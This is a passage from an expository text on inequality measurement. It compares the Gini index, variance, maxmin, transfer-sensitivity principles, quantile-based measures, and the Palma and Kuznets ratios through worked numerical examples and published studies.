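In all three pairs, the upper row becomes the lower row if the middle person gives something to both of the others. From (0, 6, 6) to (1, 1, 10), the middle person gives 1 unit to the poorest and 4 to the richest. From (0, 5, 9) to (2, 2, 10), the middle person gives 2 to the poorest and 1 to the richest. From (0, 9, 9) to (1, 6, 11), the middle person gives 1 to the poorest and 2 to the richest. Giving to the poorest person reduces inequality, and giving to the richest increases it. Maxmin depends only on what the poorest person receives, while the Gini index and the variance depend on both gifts, which they offset against each other differently.

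Suppose the person in position j gives a small amount d to the person in position i, too little to change anyone's place in the order. Compare these two with someone poorer than both. The recipient moves d further away from that person and the donor moves d closer, so the changes cancel out. They also cancel for anyone richer than both. For each person in between, however, both gaps shrink by d, and the gap between the donor and the recipient shrinks by 2d. With j − i − 1 people in between, the sum of all the gaps falls by 2d(j − i), and the Gini index falls by

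2d(j − i) / (n²μ).

Apart from the mean, this formula contains only positions. It makes no difference whether the donor is slightly or enormously richer than the recipient.

For the same transfer, the variance falls by about

2d(xⱼ − xᵢ) / n.

Here only the gap in amounts matters, and the number of people in between has no effect.

Suppose nine people have the amounts (2, 6, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 18, 22). The mean is 12, and most of the amounts are close to it. The table shows the effect of moving half a unit between various pairs of people.

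| From → to | Gap in amounts | Positions apart | Fall in Gini index | Fall in variance | Rise in minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 11 → 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 14 → 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.0041 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 22 → 18 | 4 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 22 → 2 | 20 | 8 | 0.0082 | 2.17 | 0.5 |

Moving the half unit from 11 to 10 lowers the Gini index by the same amount as moving it from 22 to 18, since both pairs are neighbours in the ranking, but the second transfer lowers the variance seven times as much. Transfers from 14 to 10 and from 6 to 2 lower the variance equally, but the first lowers the Gini index four times as much because three people rank between the donor and the recipient. A transfer counts as an improvement under maxmin only if the person with 2 receives it, whoever the donor is.

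The same rules explain the three pairs. Among three people, the middle person is one position from each of the others, so moving a unit from the middle person up to the top raises the Gini index by as much as moving a unit down to the bottom lowers it. Going from (0, 6, 6) to (1, 1, 10) moves 3 more units up than down, so the index rises. Going from (0, 5, 9) to (2, 2, 10) moves one more unit down than up, so it falls. Going from (0, 9, 9) to (1, 6, 11) moves one more unit up than down, so it rises.

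A transfer's effect on the variance depends on the gap between the two people as well as the amount transferred. In (0, 9, 9), the middle person is 9 units above the poorest and level with the richest. If the middle person gives 1 unit to the poorest, the variance falls by 5.33, and giving 2 units to the richest then raises it by only 4. In (0, 5, 9), the middle person is much closer to the poorest. Giving the poorest 2 units lowers the variance by 4 and leaves the middle person with 3, far below the richest person's 9. Giving the richest just 1 unit then raises the variance by 4.67, which is more than the first transfer lowered it.

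### The Gini index as a sum of rank weights

In the rank form of the Gini index, the person in position i has a weight of 2i − n − 1, which equals (n + 1) − 2(n − i + 1). Substituting this into the formula gives

G = (n + 1)/n − 2/(n²μ) × Σ (n − i + 1) xᵢ

When the total is fixed, only the sum on the right can change. Choosing the allocation with the lowest Gini index is then the same as choosing the one with the highest value of

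n x₁ + (n − 1) x₂ + … + 2 xₙ₋₁ + xₙ.

A unit counts n times if the poorest person has it, n − 1 times if the next poorest has it, and so on, down to once if the richest has it. For three people, these weights rank allocations with equal totals the same way as the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, because adding the same constant to every weight, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change that ranking.

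The weighted sum is also the sum of the running totals, because the poorest person's amount appears in all n of them and the richest person's only in the last. For (0, 5, 9) the running totals 0, 5 and 14 add up to 19, and for (2, 2, 10) the running totals 2, 4 and 14 add up to 20. When two Lorenz curves cross, the Gini index therefore offsets the places where one curve is higher against the places where it is lower. Maxmin compares only the first running total.

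*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) applies this equivalence to recommender systems, which choose the films or songs that a platform shows to its users. Do and Usunier want to spread users' attention more evenly across the items. The number of places on the screen is fixed, so total attention is fixed too, and maximising the weighted sum minimises the Gini index of attention. However, the weights jump whenever two items swap places in the order, so the function has kinks that standard optimisation methods cannot handle. Earlier work by Do and colleagues used the standard deviation instead because it is smoother, but this substitution can reverse a ranking in either direction, as the pair (0, 5, 9), (2, 2, 10) and the pair (0, 9, 9), (1, 6, 11) show.

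With three people, the weights 2i − n − 1 are −2, 0 and 2. The middle person drops out, and the index becomes

G = 2(x₃ − x₁) / (9μ).

For three people and a fixed total, the Gini index depends only on the gap between the largest amount and the smallest. The index therefore rises even when the smallest amount increases, if the largest increases by more. With five people, the second-smallest and second-largest amounts matter too.

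The allocations (0, 6, 6), (1, 4, 7) and (2, 2, 8) all have a total of 12 and a range of 6, so they all have a Gini index of 0.333. Their minimums are 0, 1 and 2. Their variances are 8, 6 and 8. The variance of three amounts also depends on the range, but it depends on the middle person's position as well. If a is the gap between the poorest and the middle person, b the gap between the middle person and the richest, and R the range, then

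V = 2(R² − ab) / 9.

For a given range, the variance is lowest when the middle person is halfway between the other two, and highest when the middle person is level with one of them. This is why (1, 6, 11) has a lower variance than (0, 9, 9) despite its wider range.

Mesnard (1999), in *Gini index, inequality comparisons and maximin axiom*, argues that the Gini index cannot be a valid measure because many distributions share the same value. In the simplest case, a society has two groups and everyone within a group has the same amount. The Gini index is then the poor group's share of the population minus its share of the total. In (0, 6, 6), the poor are a third of the people and have nothing, and in (2, 2, 8), they are two thirds of the people and have a third of the total, so both have a Gini index of a third. Mesnard proposes breaking such ties by maximin, which makes (2, 2, 8) more egalitarian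 because each poor person has more. But this does not settle every comparison between distributions whose Gini indices differ. For example, (0, 6, 6) has a lower index than (1, 1, 10), but its poor have less.

Ties are a weak reason to reject the Gini index, since they occur with any measure that reduces a distribution to a single number. The variance, like the Gini index, is the same for (0, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 8), and maxmin ranks (1, 1, 10) and (1, 5, 6) equally.

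### Transfer sensitivity

People who care most about the poor may want an inequality index that gives more weight to transfers near the bottom. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed this in 1976 as the principle of diminishing transfers. If two transfers have the same size and cross the same income gap, the one between poorer people should reduce inequality more. For example, moving half a unit from someone with 6 to someone with 2 should reduce it more than moving half a unit from someone with 22 to someone with 18.

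The variance does not satisfy the principle, because it falls by 0.39 in both cases. The Gini index does worse, because moving half a unit from someone with 14 to someone with 10 reduces the index four times as much as moving half a unit from someone with 6 to someone with 2, although the gap is the same and the people are richer. Among indices that add up a function of each amount, the principle holds for those in which the value of an extra unit falls quickly among the poor and more slowly among the rich. The square root and the logarithm have this property.

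Shorrocks and Foster (1987), in *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures*, turned the idea into a test for whole allocations. They combine a progressive transfer with a regressive transfer, from a poorer person to a richer one, higher up the list. The two transfers are sized so that the variance stays the same. An index is transfer-sensitive if it satisfies the ordinary transfer principle and also falls after any such combination. For example, (0, 6, 6) becomes (2, 2, 8) when the middle person gives 2 units to the poorest and 2 to the richest. The variance is 8 before and after, and the Gini index does not change either, but every transfer-sensitive index falls, and maxmin also favours (2, 2, 8).

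When two allocations have the same total and their Lorenz curves cross only once, the test reduces to comparing variances. All transfer-sensitive indices rank the allocation whose curve is higher before the crossing as less unequal exactly when its variance is no higher than the other's.

The allocation whose Lorenz curve starts higher differs from the other by progressive transfers near the bottom and regressive transfers higher up. The variance gives transfers across the same gap the same weight wherever they occur. If the progressive transfers outweigh the regressive ones under the variance, they also do so under any transfer-sensitive index, which gives extra weight to transfers near the bottom. If they do not, some transfer-sensitive index is close enough to the variance to rank the two allocations the same way.

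The Lorenz curve for (1, 6, 11) starts above the curve for (0, 9, 9) and crosses it once, and (1, 6, 11) has the lower variance, 16.67 against 18. Every transfer-sensitive index therefore ranks (1, 6, 11) as less unequal, as maxmin does. The Gini index ranks (0, 9, 9) as less unequal because it is not transfer-sensitive. Someone who accepts both the transfer principle and Kolm's addition to it has a reason to set the Gini ranking aside in this case.

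The rule does not settle the other two pairs, since (2, 2, 10) and (1, 1, 10) both start higher but have the larger variance. Transfer-sensitive indices do not all rank these pairs the same way, as three examples show. The Theil index divides each person's amount by the mean, multiplies that ratio by its logarithm, and averages the results. The sum of the amounts, each raised to the power 1.9, is an index very close to the variance. For both indices, a higher value means more inequality. The sum of the square roots of the amounts is a welfare score, so a higher value is better.

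| Allocation | Theil index | Sum of amounts to the power 1.9 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 9) | 0.447 | 86.3 | 5.24 |
| (2, 2, 10) | 0.302 | 86.9 | 5.99 |
| | | | |
| (0, 6, 6) | 0.405 | 60.2 | 4.90 |
| (1, 1, 10) | 0.533 | 81.4 | 5.16 |

The Theil index and the square roots agree with maxmin about (2, 2, 10), and only the index closest to the variance disagrees. With (1, 1, 10), the Theil index also disagrees, and the square roots still agree, but only narrowly. The middle person loses 5 units, of which 4 go to the richest, and this loss outweighs the poorest person's gain in any index that gives only moderate extra weight to the bottom.

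When the curves cross once and the minimums differ, maxmin always favours the allocation whose curve starts higher. So if the variance agrees with maxmin, every transfer-sensitive index does as well. This matters in practice because single crossings are common. When Anthony Atkinson compared the income distributions of twelve countries in 1973, the Lorenz curves did not cross in 24% of the 66 pairs, crossed once in 71%, and crossed more than once in only 5%. (Lorenz curves compare shares, so the same approach works for countries with different average incomes if the coefficient of variation takes the place of the variance.)

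### Counting positions instead of gaps

Kolm's principle compares transfers across the same gap in income. Also in 1976, Farhad Mehran proposed an alternative that compares transfers across the same number of positions in the income ranking. Aaberge explains in *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations* (2003) that this version suits indices that weight people by rank. The Gini index is neutral by this standard, because it gives the same weight to any two transfers across the same number of positions.

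For three people, Mehran's principle requires the poorest person's weight to exceed the middle person's by more than the middle person's exceeds the richest's. Call the first difference the lower step and the second the upper step. The Gini weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 have two equal steps of 2/9. Whether a rank-weighted score agrees with maxmin about each pair depends on the ratio between the steps:

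- It favours (2, 2, 10) over (0, 5, 9) if the lower step is more than half the upper step.
- It favours (1, 6, 11) over (0, 9, 9) if the lower step is more than twice the upper step.
- It favours (1, 1, 10) over (0, 6, 6) if the lower step is more than four times the upper step.

Every index that satisfies Mehran's principle meets the condition for (2, 2, 10), but for each of the other conditions, some of these indices fail it. The Gini index now has the role that the variance had under Kolm's version. If two Lorenz curves cross once, all rank-weighted indices that satisfy Mehran's principle favour the allocation whose curve starts higher if and only if its Gini index is no higher than the other's. This follows from Aaberge's more general condition, which adds up the heights of each Lorenz curve from the bottom and requires one allocation to stay ahead in this running total at every stage.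 With a single crossing, the allocation that starts ahead can fall behind only towards the end, and its final total depends on the Gini index.

The two versions of transfer sensitivity therefore support maxmin in different cases. Indices that follow Kolm's version all agree about (1, 6, 11) but disagree about (2, 2, 10), and the reverse is true of rank-weighted indices that follow Mehran's. Someone who wants to give the poor extra weight still has to decide whether to measure the distance between two people by income or by rank.

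The transfer principle also does not require extra weight at the bottom. Aaberge points out that someone who accepts it may regard a transfer between people a given number of positions apart as more equalising the higher up it takes place. A person who worries mainly about the concentration of wealth at the top could reasonably take this view. For them, the upper step is larger than the lower one, and (1, 6, 11) and (1, 1, 10) are both more unequal than the allocations that maxmin ranks below them.

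### Is the Gini index most sensitive to the middle?

A common criticism of the Gini index is that it responds too much to changes in the middle of the distribution. It goes back to Atkinson's 1970 article, which concluded that the index gives more weight to transfers in the centre than in the tails. Many economists and statistical agencies have since repeated the criticism, sometimes in stronger terms. If it were right, it would be a simple explanation of why the index disagrees with maxmin.

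Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes in the middle…?*, argues that it is not. The effect of a small transfer depends on the difference in rank, so a transfer between people of adjacent rank has the same effect anywhere in the distribution. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest has the biggest effect, and giving the same amount to the median person instead has half that effect. The rank weights are largest in absolute value at the two ends and zero at the median.

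Atkinson and Gastwirth disagree largely about what to hold constant. Atkinson compares transfers across the same income gap, while Gastwirth compares transfers across different numbers of positions. In the list of nine people, moving half a unit across a gap of 4 reduces the Gini index by 0.0041 in the crowded middle and by 0.0010 at either end, as Atkinson's argument predicts. But the transfer from the richest to the poorest reduces it by 0.0082, twice as much as the transfer in the middle. The criticism therefore holds for transfers across a fixed income gap if most people are near the middle, but it is wrong as a general statement about which people count most.

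A 2015 Australian Bureau of Statistics guide gives a different reason for the criticism, that people are most likely to change places where the distribution is most crowded. Gastwirth's analysis of larger transfers shows that changing places has the opposite effect. Once the recipient has overtaken someone, any further gain widens the gap between them, so each person overtaken makes the total fall in the index smaller.

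To illustrate this, Gastwirth starts from the average incomes of the five fifths of American households in 2013 and adds four more, three of them near the middle, to make a list of nine. The third to sixth incomes lie close together, between about $48,300 and $54,300. The table shows what happens to the index, initially 0.417, when one household gives $10,000 to another. (These figures leave out pairs of a household with itself, so they are an eighth larger than under the modern formula.)

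| Donor → recipient, by rank | Change in Gini index |
|---|---|
| 9th (richest) → 1st (poorest) | −0.031 |
| 9th → 2nd | −0.027 |
| 9th → 5th (median) | −0.012 |
| 9th → 8th | −0.004 |
| 6th → 1st | −0.012 |
| 6th → 5th | +0.007 |

If the median household had not overtaken anyone, the transfer from the richest would have lowered the index by 0.015 instead of 0.012. The last transfer raises the index because it moves $10,000 between two households that were only $2,000 apart, which leaves them further apart.

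The Gini index can disagree with maxmin because it also depends on the middle of the distribution, where gains can make up for losses at the bottom. In an example from Aymeric and Magdalou, four people have (1, 2, 5, 6). If the person with 5 gives 1 unit to the person with 2, the distribution becomes (1, 3, 4, 6) and the Gini index falls from 0.321 to 0.286, although the poorest person gains nothing.

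Suppose the poorest person then gives half a unit to the second poorest, making the list (0.5, 3.5, 4, 6). This second transfer is regressive and raises the Gini index to 0.304, but both the index and the variance (3.88 against 4.25) are still lower than at the start. By both measures, the two changes together reduce inequality, although the poorest person has lost half of what they had. Under maxmin, no amount of equalising in the middle could make up for that loss.

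## What do quantile ranges record, and what do they miss?

A transfer from a poorer person to a richer one can lower a quantile range. It always raises the Gini index and the variance, although in both measures a gain in the middle of the list can outweigh a loss at the bottom. If the poorest person in (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) gives 3 units to the second poorest, the list becomes (0, 6, 7, 8, 9). The interquartile range falls from 4 to 2, even though the minimum falls from 3 to 0, the Gini index rises from 0.213 to 0.267 and the variance rises from 5.2 to 10.

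### Why a quantile range can fall when the poorest lose

A quantile range depends only on the amounts at two positions. With five people, the lower quartile is the amount held by the second-poorest person, and a gift to that person raises the quartile by the same amount whether the donor is the poorest person or the richest.

The upper quartile has the same weakness. If the person with 8 gives 1 unit to the person with 9, the list becomes (3, 4, 6, 7, 10). The interquartile range falls from 4 to 3, even though the variance rises from 5.2 to 6. Both transfers went from a poorer person to a richer one, so no Schur-convex index could have fallen.

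Economists often prefer the P90/P10 ratio, which divides the income at the 90th percentile by the income at the 10th. Unlike the interquartile range, this ratio stays the same if everyone's income doubles, but it still violates the transfer principle, even in the weak form. The World Bank's handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* (2013), gives an example in which the 10th percentile is $100 and the 90th is $2,000, a ratio of 20. The poorest person in the country then gives $20 to the richest person in the bottom tenth, whose income sets the 10th percentile. That income rises to $120 and the ratio falls to 16.7. (The handbook rescales the ratio to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale it falls from 0.95 to 0.94.)

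Losses below the 10th percentile need not change the ratio. In a country of 60 million, nearly 6 million people could lose all their income without affecting it, provided the person at the 10th percentile kept the same income. A quantile range can also be zero when incomes are unequal. The interquartile range of (0, 6, 6, 6, 12) is zero, but its Gini index is 0.32, well above the 0.213 of (3, 4, 6, 8, 9).

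### The minimum is a quantile too

Maxmin, like a single quantile, depends only on the amount at one position, in this case the lowest. If the person with 4 in the example gives 1 unit to the person with 9, the list becomes (3, 3, 6, 8, 10). The interquartile range rises from 4 to 5, but the minimum is still 3.

Any quantile above the minimum can rise because a poorer person has lost, but the minimum cannot, since nobody is poorer. A progressive transfer never lowers the minimum, and for the same reason it never raises the maximum. The full range, from the smallest amount to the largest, is therefore the only gap between two positions that always satisfies the weak transfer principle. In the opening example, the full range rises from 6 to 9, while the interquartile range moves in the wrong direction.

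### The average of the poorest fraction

Someone who finds the minimum too narrow, because it depends on a single person, might look at the 10th percentile or the lower quartile. A better replacement is the average amount held by everyone in the poorest fraction p of the population, which the World Bank handbook calls a lower partial mean. With n people and p = k/n, it is the running total of the k smallest amounts divided by k:

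(x₁ + … + xₖ) / k

The average amount in the worst-off fraction p is the minimum if p is 1/n and the mean if p is 1. The table compares this average with the largest amount in the same fraction.

| Poorest fraction | Average in (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) | Average in (0, 6, 7, 8, 9) | Top amount in (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) | Top amount in (0, 6, 7, 8, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
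| 60% | 4.33 | 4.33 | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 8 | 8 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The second-smallest amount rises from 4 to 6, but the average amount held by the two poorest people falls from 3.5 to 3. A progressive transfer never lowers a running total, so it never lowers any of these averages. It raises a group's average only if it moves something from people outside the group to people inside it.

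So p sets how many people count as the worst off. A small p protects only the very poorest. A larger p counts more people, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. For example, if the poorest person gives 1 unit to the second poorest, the minimum falls from 3 to 2, but the average of the poorest 40% stays at 3.5. At p = 1 the average covers everyone, so no transfer changes it.

These averages can also rise in every group while falling in the whole population, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out for the poorest 20%. The same can happen with the poorest half. Suppose two people in one region have (2, 8) and two in another have (20, 21). A year later the regions have (3, 5) and (21, 21). The poorer half has gained in each region, from 2 to 3 and from 20 to 21, but the average of the two poorest people in the whole population has fallen from 5 to 4.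 The minimum can't fall overall while rising in each region, because the overall minimum is always the lower of the two regional ones.

### The quantile ratio index

The P90/P10 ratio uses only one pair of positions. Prendergast and Staudte (2016), in *A Simple and Effective Inequality Measure*, proposed averaging over all symmetrical pairs. Each income below the median has a partner equally far from the other end of the ranking, so the 10th percentile goes with the 90th and the 25th with the 75th. Let R(p) be the ratio of the lower income to the higher one when the lower is at position p/2 and the higher at 1 − p/2. The quantile ratio index is

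I = 1 − ∫₀¹ R(p) dp

It runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1. In words, it is the average relative gap between an income below the median and its partner. With five people, the poorest is paired with the richest and the second poorest with the second richest, while the middle person is their own partner. The formula becomes

I = 0.8 − 0.4 (x₁/x₅ + x₂/x₄)

For (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) this is 0.8 − 0.4 (3/9 + 4/8) = 0.467. The table shows what happens as the poorest person gives more to the second poorest.

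| Units given | Allocation | Minimum | Interquartile range | Quantile ratio index | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) | 3 | 4 | 0.467 | 0.213 |
| 1 | (2, 5, 6, 8, 9) | 2 | 3 | 0.461 | 0.227 |
| 2 | (1, 6, 6, 8, 9) | 1 | 2 | 0.456 | 0.240 |
| 3 | (0, 6, 7, 8, 9) | 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.267 |

The index rises after the third unit, as it should, but falls after the first two. The first unit lowers the poorest person's ratio by 1/9 and raises the second poorest person's by 1/8. A unit counts for at least as much in the second ratio as in the first, because the poorest person's partner is always at least as rich as the second poorest person's. The third unit differs because the recipient overtakes the middle person, so the second-smallest amount stays at 6.

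The same happens at the top. When the person with 8 gives 1 unit to the person with 9, the index falls from 0.467 to 0.451. A transfer from a poorer to a richer person in the same half of the population can lower the index but never raise it, as long as nobody changes rank. For given totals in the two halves, the index is therefore highest when everyone within each half has the same amount. If half the people have nothing and the other half share everything equally, the index is 1 but the Gini index is only 0.5.

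Prendergast and Staudte regard a similar case as a point in their index's favour. For a population split into two equally large groups with very different incomes, they calculate a Gini index of about 0.49 and a quantile ratio index of about 0.91, and they think the higher figure better captures the disparity. That is reasonable if the question is how far apart the two groups are. But the same feature lets the index fall when income moves from the poorest person to someone slightly less poor, which is hard to defend to anyone who cares about the worst off.

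The index does satisfy a more limited transfer principle, as does every ratio of two symmetrical quantiles. Suppose a person above the median gives something to a person below it, and the median doesn't change. No amount in the lower half of the sorted list can fall and no amount in the upper half can rise, so neither the ratio nor the gap between the two quantiles can increase. If the person with 8 gives 1 unit to the person with 4, the interquartile range falls from 4 to 2 and the index from 0.467 to 0.381. Quantile measures can give the wrong result when the donor and the recipient are on the same side of the median, or when the transfer moves the median.

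### The case for quantiles

The strongest reason to use quantiles is that incomes are often recorded badly, particularly at the top. Suppose a clerk types 900 instead of 9 for the richest person in the example. The interquartile range stays at 4, but the Gini index jumps from 0.213 to 0.781, close to its maximum of 0.8, and the variance goes from 5.2 to about 128,000. The quantile ratio index rises only from 0.467 to 0.599, because a single false income at the top can at most reduce one of the ratios to zero.

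Real data show the same pattern. Prendergast and Staudte estimated both indices from 2,492 Danish fire insurance claims, a few of them very large. The estimates were similar, 0.515 for the Gini index and 0.534 for the quantile ratio index, but the Gini estimate's standard error was more than three times as large (0.023 against 0.007). They also removed the largest observation for men from data on doctor visits by older Americans. The men's quantile ratio index fell only from 0.612 to 0.611, but the difference between the men's and women's Gini indices came close to statistical significance, which it had not done before.

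Official tables can also leave the top incomes unspecified. The Australian statistics for weekly household income in 1995 end with a category of "$5000 or more", so calculating a Gini index from them requires a guess about how the incomes in that category are spread. Prendergast and Staudte tried four assumptions and drew a sample of 500 households under each. Their estimates of the Gini index ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, and those of the quantile ratio index from 0.60 to 0.64.

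The Gini index divides by the mean, so it is undefined when the mean is infinite, but quantiles still exist. This problem is more theoretical, since any actual list of incomes has a finite mean, but statisticians often describe incomes with a mathematical curve, and some of the curves they use for top incomes have upper tails so heavy that the mean is infinite. For one such curve, a Pareto distribution, the quantile ratio index is 0.773.

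Confidence intervals for the Gini index can be unreliable even when the mean is finite. Prendergast and Staudte simulated 95% confidence intervals using samples from a Pareto distribution with a finite mean but an infinite variance. The intervals for the Gini index contained the true value 75% of the time with samples of 100 people, and 89% of the time with samples of 5,000. The intervals for the quantile ratio index contained it 98% and 96% of the time.

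Although the P90/P10 ratio is robust, Prendergast and Staudte (2017) warn in *Decomposing the Quantile Ratio Index* that it has a large standard error even in big samples, because it relies on two points. The quantile ratio index reduces this error by averaging over all the quantile pairs, and it also shows which parts of the population contribute most to the measured inequality. For a lognormal distribution, a common model of incomes, the index is 0.664, and the pairs between the poorest fifth and the richest fifth account for 55% of it.

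Quantiles are also easy to explain. Readers need no formula to understand "the person at the 90th percentile earns ten times as much as the person at the 10th." The World Bank handbook calls such measures crude but says they convey tangible information, and it recommends them especially when data are missing for part of the distribution.

The interquartile range is robust to errors for the same reason that it misses losses among the poorest. If the poorest person's amount in the example changes from 3 to 0, the range stays at 4 whether a clerk made a mistake or the person lost everything. Errors at the top don't affect maxmin, but one false zero at the bottom determines its result. The average of the poorest tenth or fifth is a compromise, since a false zero is only one of the many amounts averaged.

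### The Kuznets and Palma ratios

A ratio can also compare group averages instead of quantiles. The Kuznets ratio divides the average income of the richest 20% by that of the poorest 40%. In the example it is 9/3.5, or 2.57. After the poorest person gives 3 units to the second poorest, it rises to 9/3, or 3, as it should, since the transfer increases inequality.

The Kuznets ratio satisfies the weak transfer principle because a progressive transfer never raises the average of the richest group or lowers the average of the poorest group. The ratio can still fall when the poorest person loses, if others in the poorest group gain enough from people outside it. Suppose the second poorest person receives 1 unit from the poorest and half a unit from the richest, giving the list (2, 5.5, 6, 8, 8.5). The Kuznets ratio falls to 2.27, and the minimum falls from 3 to 2. The Gini index also falls, to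 0.207, so here the ratio offsets a loss against a gain much as the Gini index does.

The Palma ratio, named after the economist Gabriel Palma, divides the share of national income received by the richest 10% by the share received by the poorest 40%. Because it compares total shares, not averages, it is 0.25 in a perfectly equal country. Palma had noticed that the 50% of people in between receive about half of national income almost everywhere. If their share hardly varies, inequality depends on how the top and the bottom divide the other half.

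Cobham and Sumner (2013), in *Is It All About the Tails*, examined income shares in 79 low- and middle-income countries around 1990 and 2010. In eight out of ten cases, the middle 50% of the population received between 45% and 55% of income. The share of the richest 10% ranged from 19% to 65%, and the share of the poorest 40% from 3% to 25%.

They then made a more surprising claim, that the two shares in the Palma ratio almost completely determine the Gini index. Let T be the share of the richest 10% and B the share of the poorest 40%. In 826 observations from a World Bank database, the formula

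G ≈ 0.419 + 0.581 T − 1.195 B

accounted for practically all the variation in the Gini index. Cobham and Sumner concluded that the Gini index, as usually calculated, contains no more information than the Palma ratio and is harder to understand.

The formula cannot hold for every distribution. Cobham and Sumner construct two in which the richest 10% have 40% of the income and the poorest 40% have 10%. The Gini index is 0.450 if everyone within each group, including the middle 50%, has the same income, and 0.497 if incomes differ moderately within the middle and poorest groups. The formula gives 0.532 for both. It therefore describes how incomes typically vary within the groups in the database, and it could be quite inaccurate for a country with an unusual pattern.

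The data may also exaggerate the fit. The World Bank often has only grouped figures, so it fits a smooth Lorenz curve to them and calculates the Gini index from the curve. If the curve has few adjustable parameters, two shares can explain most of the variation in the index. Cobham and Sumner raise this possibility. When they used Gini values reported by the original sources, the two shares explained 98% to 99% of the variation in the larger samples and 90% to 94% in the smaller samples of consumption surveys. They also found that most other pairs of shares, such as the top and bottom 20%, predicted the Gini index about as well. The result is good evidence that the usual Gini figures contain less detail than they seem to, but it does little to support the Palma ratio in particular.

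If the middle group had exactly half of the income, T would be 0.5 − B, and the Palma ratio would be (0.5 − B)/B. The ratio would then depend only on B, so among countries with the same mean income, a lower ratio would always mean a higher average income for the poorest 40%. The less the middle group's share varies, the closer the Palma ratio comes to measuring the average income of the poorest 40% relative to the mean.

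Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies global inequality, objected early on that the Palma ratio can rise when the poor gain, if the top gains more at the expense of the middle. The Center for Global Development's *Palma vs Gini* (2013), a blog post defending the ratio, replied that this had happened in only one of 76 countries. In that country, Burundi, the share of the poorest 40% rose from 20.0% to 20.8% and that of the richest 10% from 26.6% to 28.0%. The Palma ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.35, while the Gini index fell from 33.33 to 33.27 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The share of the poorest 40% had risen and that of the poorest 90% had fallen, so the Lorenz curves crossed, and it is not surprising that the two measures disagreed slightly.

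The post also used Moldova and Mexico to argue that the Gini index was the misleading measure. In its figures, the Gini index fell slightly in both countries while the Palma ratio rose steeply, in Mexico from 0.80 to 2.81. These examples look unreliable because the post's starting Palma ratios were probably wrong. Cobham and Sumner's paper, published later the same year, puts Mexico's ratio around 1990 above 3.39, and Moldova's above 1.33 instead of the post's 0.81.

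Milanovic's *Why I am still not excited by the Palma index* (2015) makes the more basic objection that the ratio depends on a pattern that happens to hold now. He attributes the pattern to the shape of income distributions, in which the mean usually falls in the seventh tenth of the population. Incomes around there therefore grow at roughly the same rate as the mean, and their share stays constant. But other boundaries would work as well. Alice Krozer had found that the stable group extends up to the 95th percentile, and redefined the ratio to use only the richest 5%. Milanovic asks whether economists would have to change the formula again if the stable part of the distribution moved. There is reason to worry about this in some rich countries. Cobham and Sumner report that the income share of the middle three fifths of Americans, a slightly different group from Palma's, fell from 53.2% to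 45.7% between 1968 and 2011.

Cobham, Schlogl and Sumner (2015), in *Inequality and the Tails*, reply that the original claim was only that the middle share is more stable than the shares of the top and the bottom, not that it is fixed. In newer data it had still changed the least of the three. They add that the share of the richest 10% would matter even if this pattern broke down. Their reply answers the objection that the ratio would become useless, but it doesn't address the objection that its boundaries are arbitrary.

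Milanovic also objects that the Palma ratio is unaffected by transfers within each of its three groups, a flaw he thinks should disqualify any inequality measure. Cobham and colleagues accept that the ratio does not reflect changes within the middle group and suggest that its other advantages may make up for this. For anyone concerned with the worst off, its insensitivity to transfers within the bottom group is more serious. The ratio would not change if the poorest tenth of a country lost all their income to the next three tenths.

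## What happens when allocations differ in their total?

If two people who have 1 unit each could have 2 and 10 instead, both would gain. Maxmin favours the change because the smaller amount would double, but the Gini index would rise from 0 to 0.333 and the variance from 0 to 16. Measured inequality can therefore rise when everyone becomes better off, and reversing the change shows that it can also fall when everyone becomes worse off. Neither can happen with a fixed total, because one person's gain is then another's loss.

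A Pareto improvement is a change that gives someone more and no one less. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible allocation is a Pareto improvement on it.

### Which gains raise measured inequality?

Some Pareto improvements lower an inequality index. A small gain lowers the variance if the recipient has less than the mean, and raises it if the recipient has more. For the Gini index, the recipient's rank matters. If the total is T and the person in position i gains a small amount d, the index changes by about

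(d/T) × ((2i − n − 1)/n − G)

The fraction (2i − n − 1)/n, the person's rank weight divided by n, measures how much the gain widens or narrows the gaps between people. The −G appears because a larger total shrinks the existing gaps relative to the mean. The index rises only if the fraction is larger than G. In a country with a Gini index of 0.4, a small gain raises the index if it goes to someone in the richest 30% and lowers it otherwise.

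The same gain can lower the variance and raise the Gini index. In (4, 5, 6, 7, 18), the mean is 8 and the Gini index is 0.3. The person with 7 is below the mean, but the share of people with less than 7 exceeds the share with more by 0.4, which is greater than the Gini index. If that person gains 1 unit, the variance falls from 26 to 25.76 and the Gini index rises from 0.300 to 0.302.

### Relative and absolute indices

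Suppose two people have amounts (1, 2), which either grow tenfold, to (10, 20), or by 10 units each, to (11, 12).

| Allocation | Minimum | Gini index | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (10, 20) | 10 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 5 | 25 |
| (11, 12) | 11 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A relative index, such as the Gini index or the coefficient of variation, does not change when everyone's amount grows in the same proportion. An absolute index, such as the standard deviation, the variance or the interquartile range, does not change when everyone receives the same extra amount. (Dalton's older distinction went by the units of the measure.)

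The distinction between relative and absolute measures does not matter when the total is fixed. Multiplying the Gini index by the mean gives an absolute index equal to half the average gap between people, and multiplying the coefficient of variation by the mean gives the standard deviation. When every allocation has the same mean, this multiplication cannot change their ranking.

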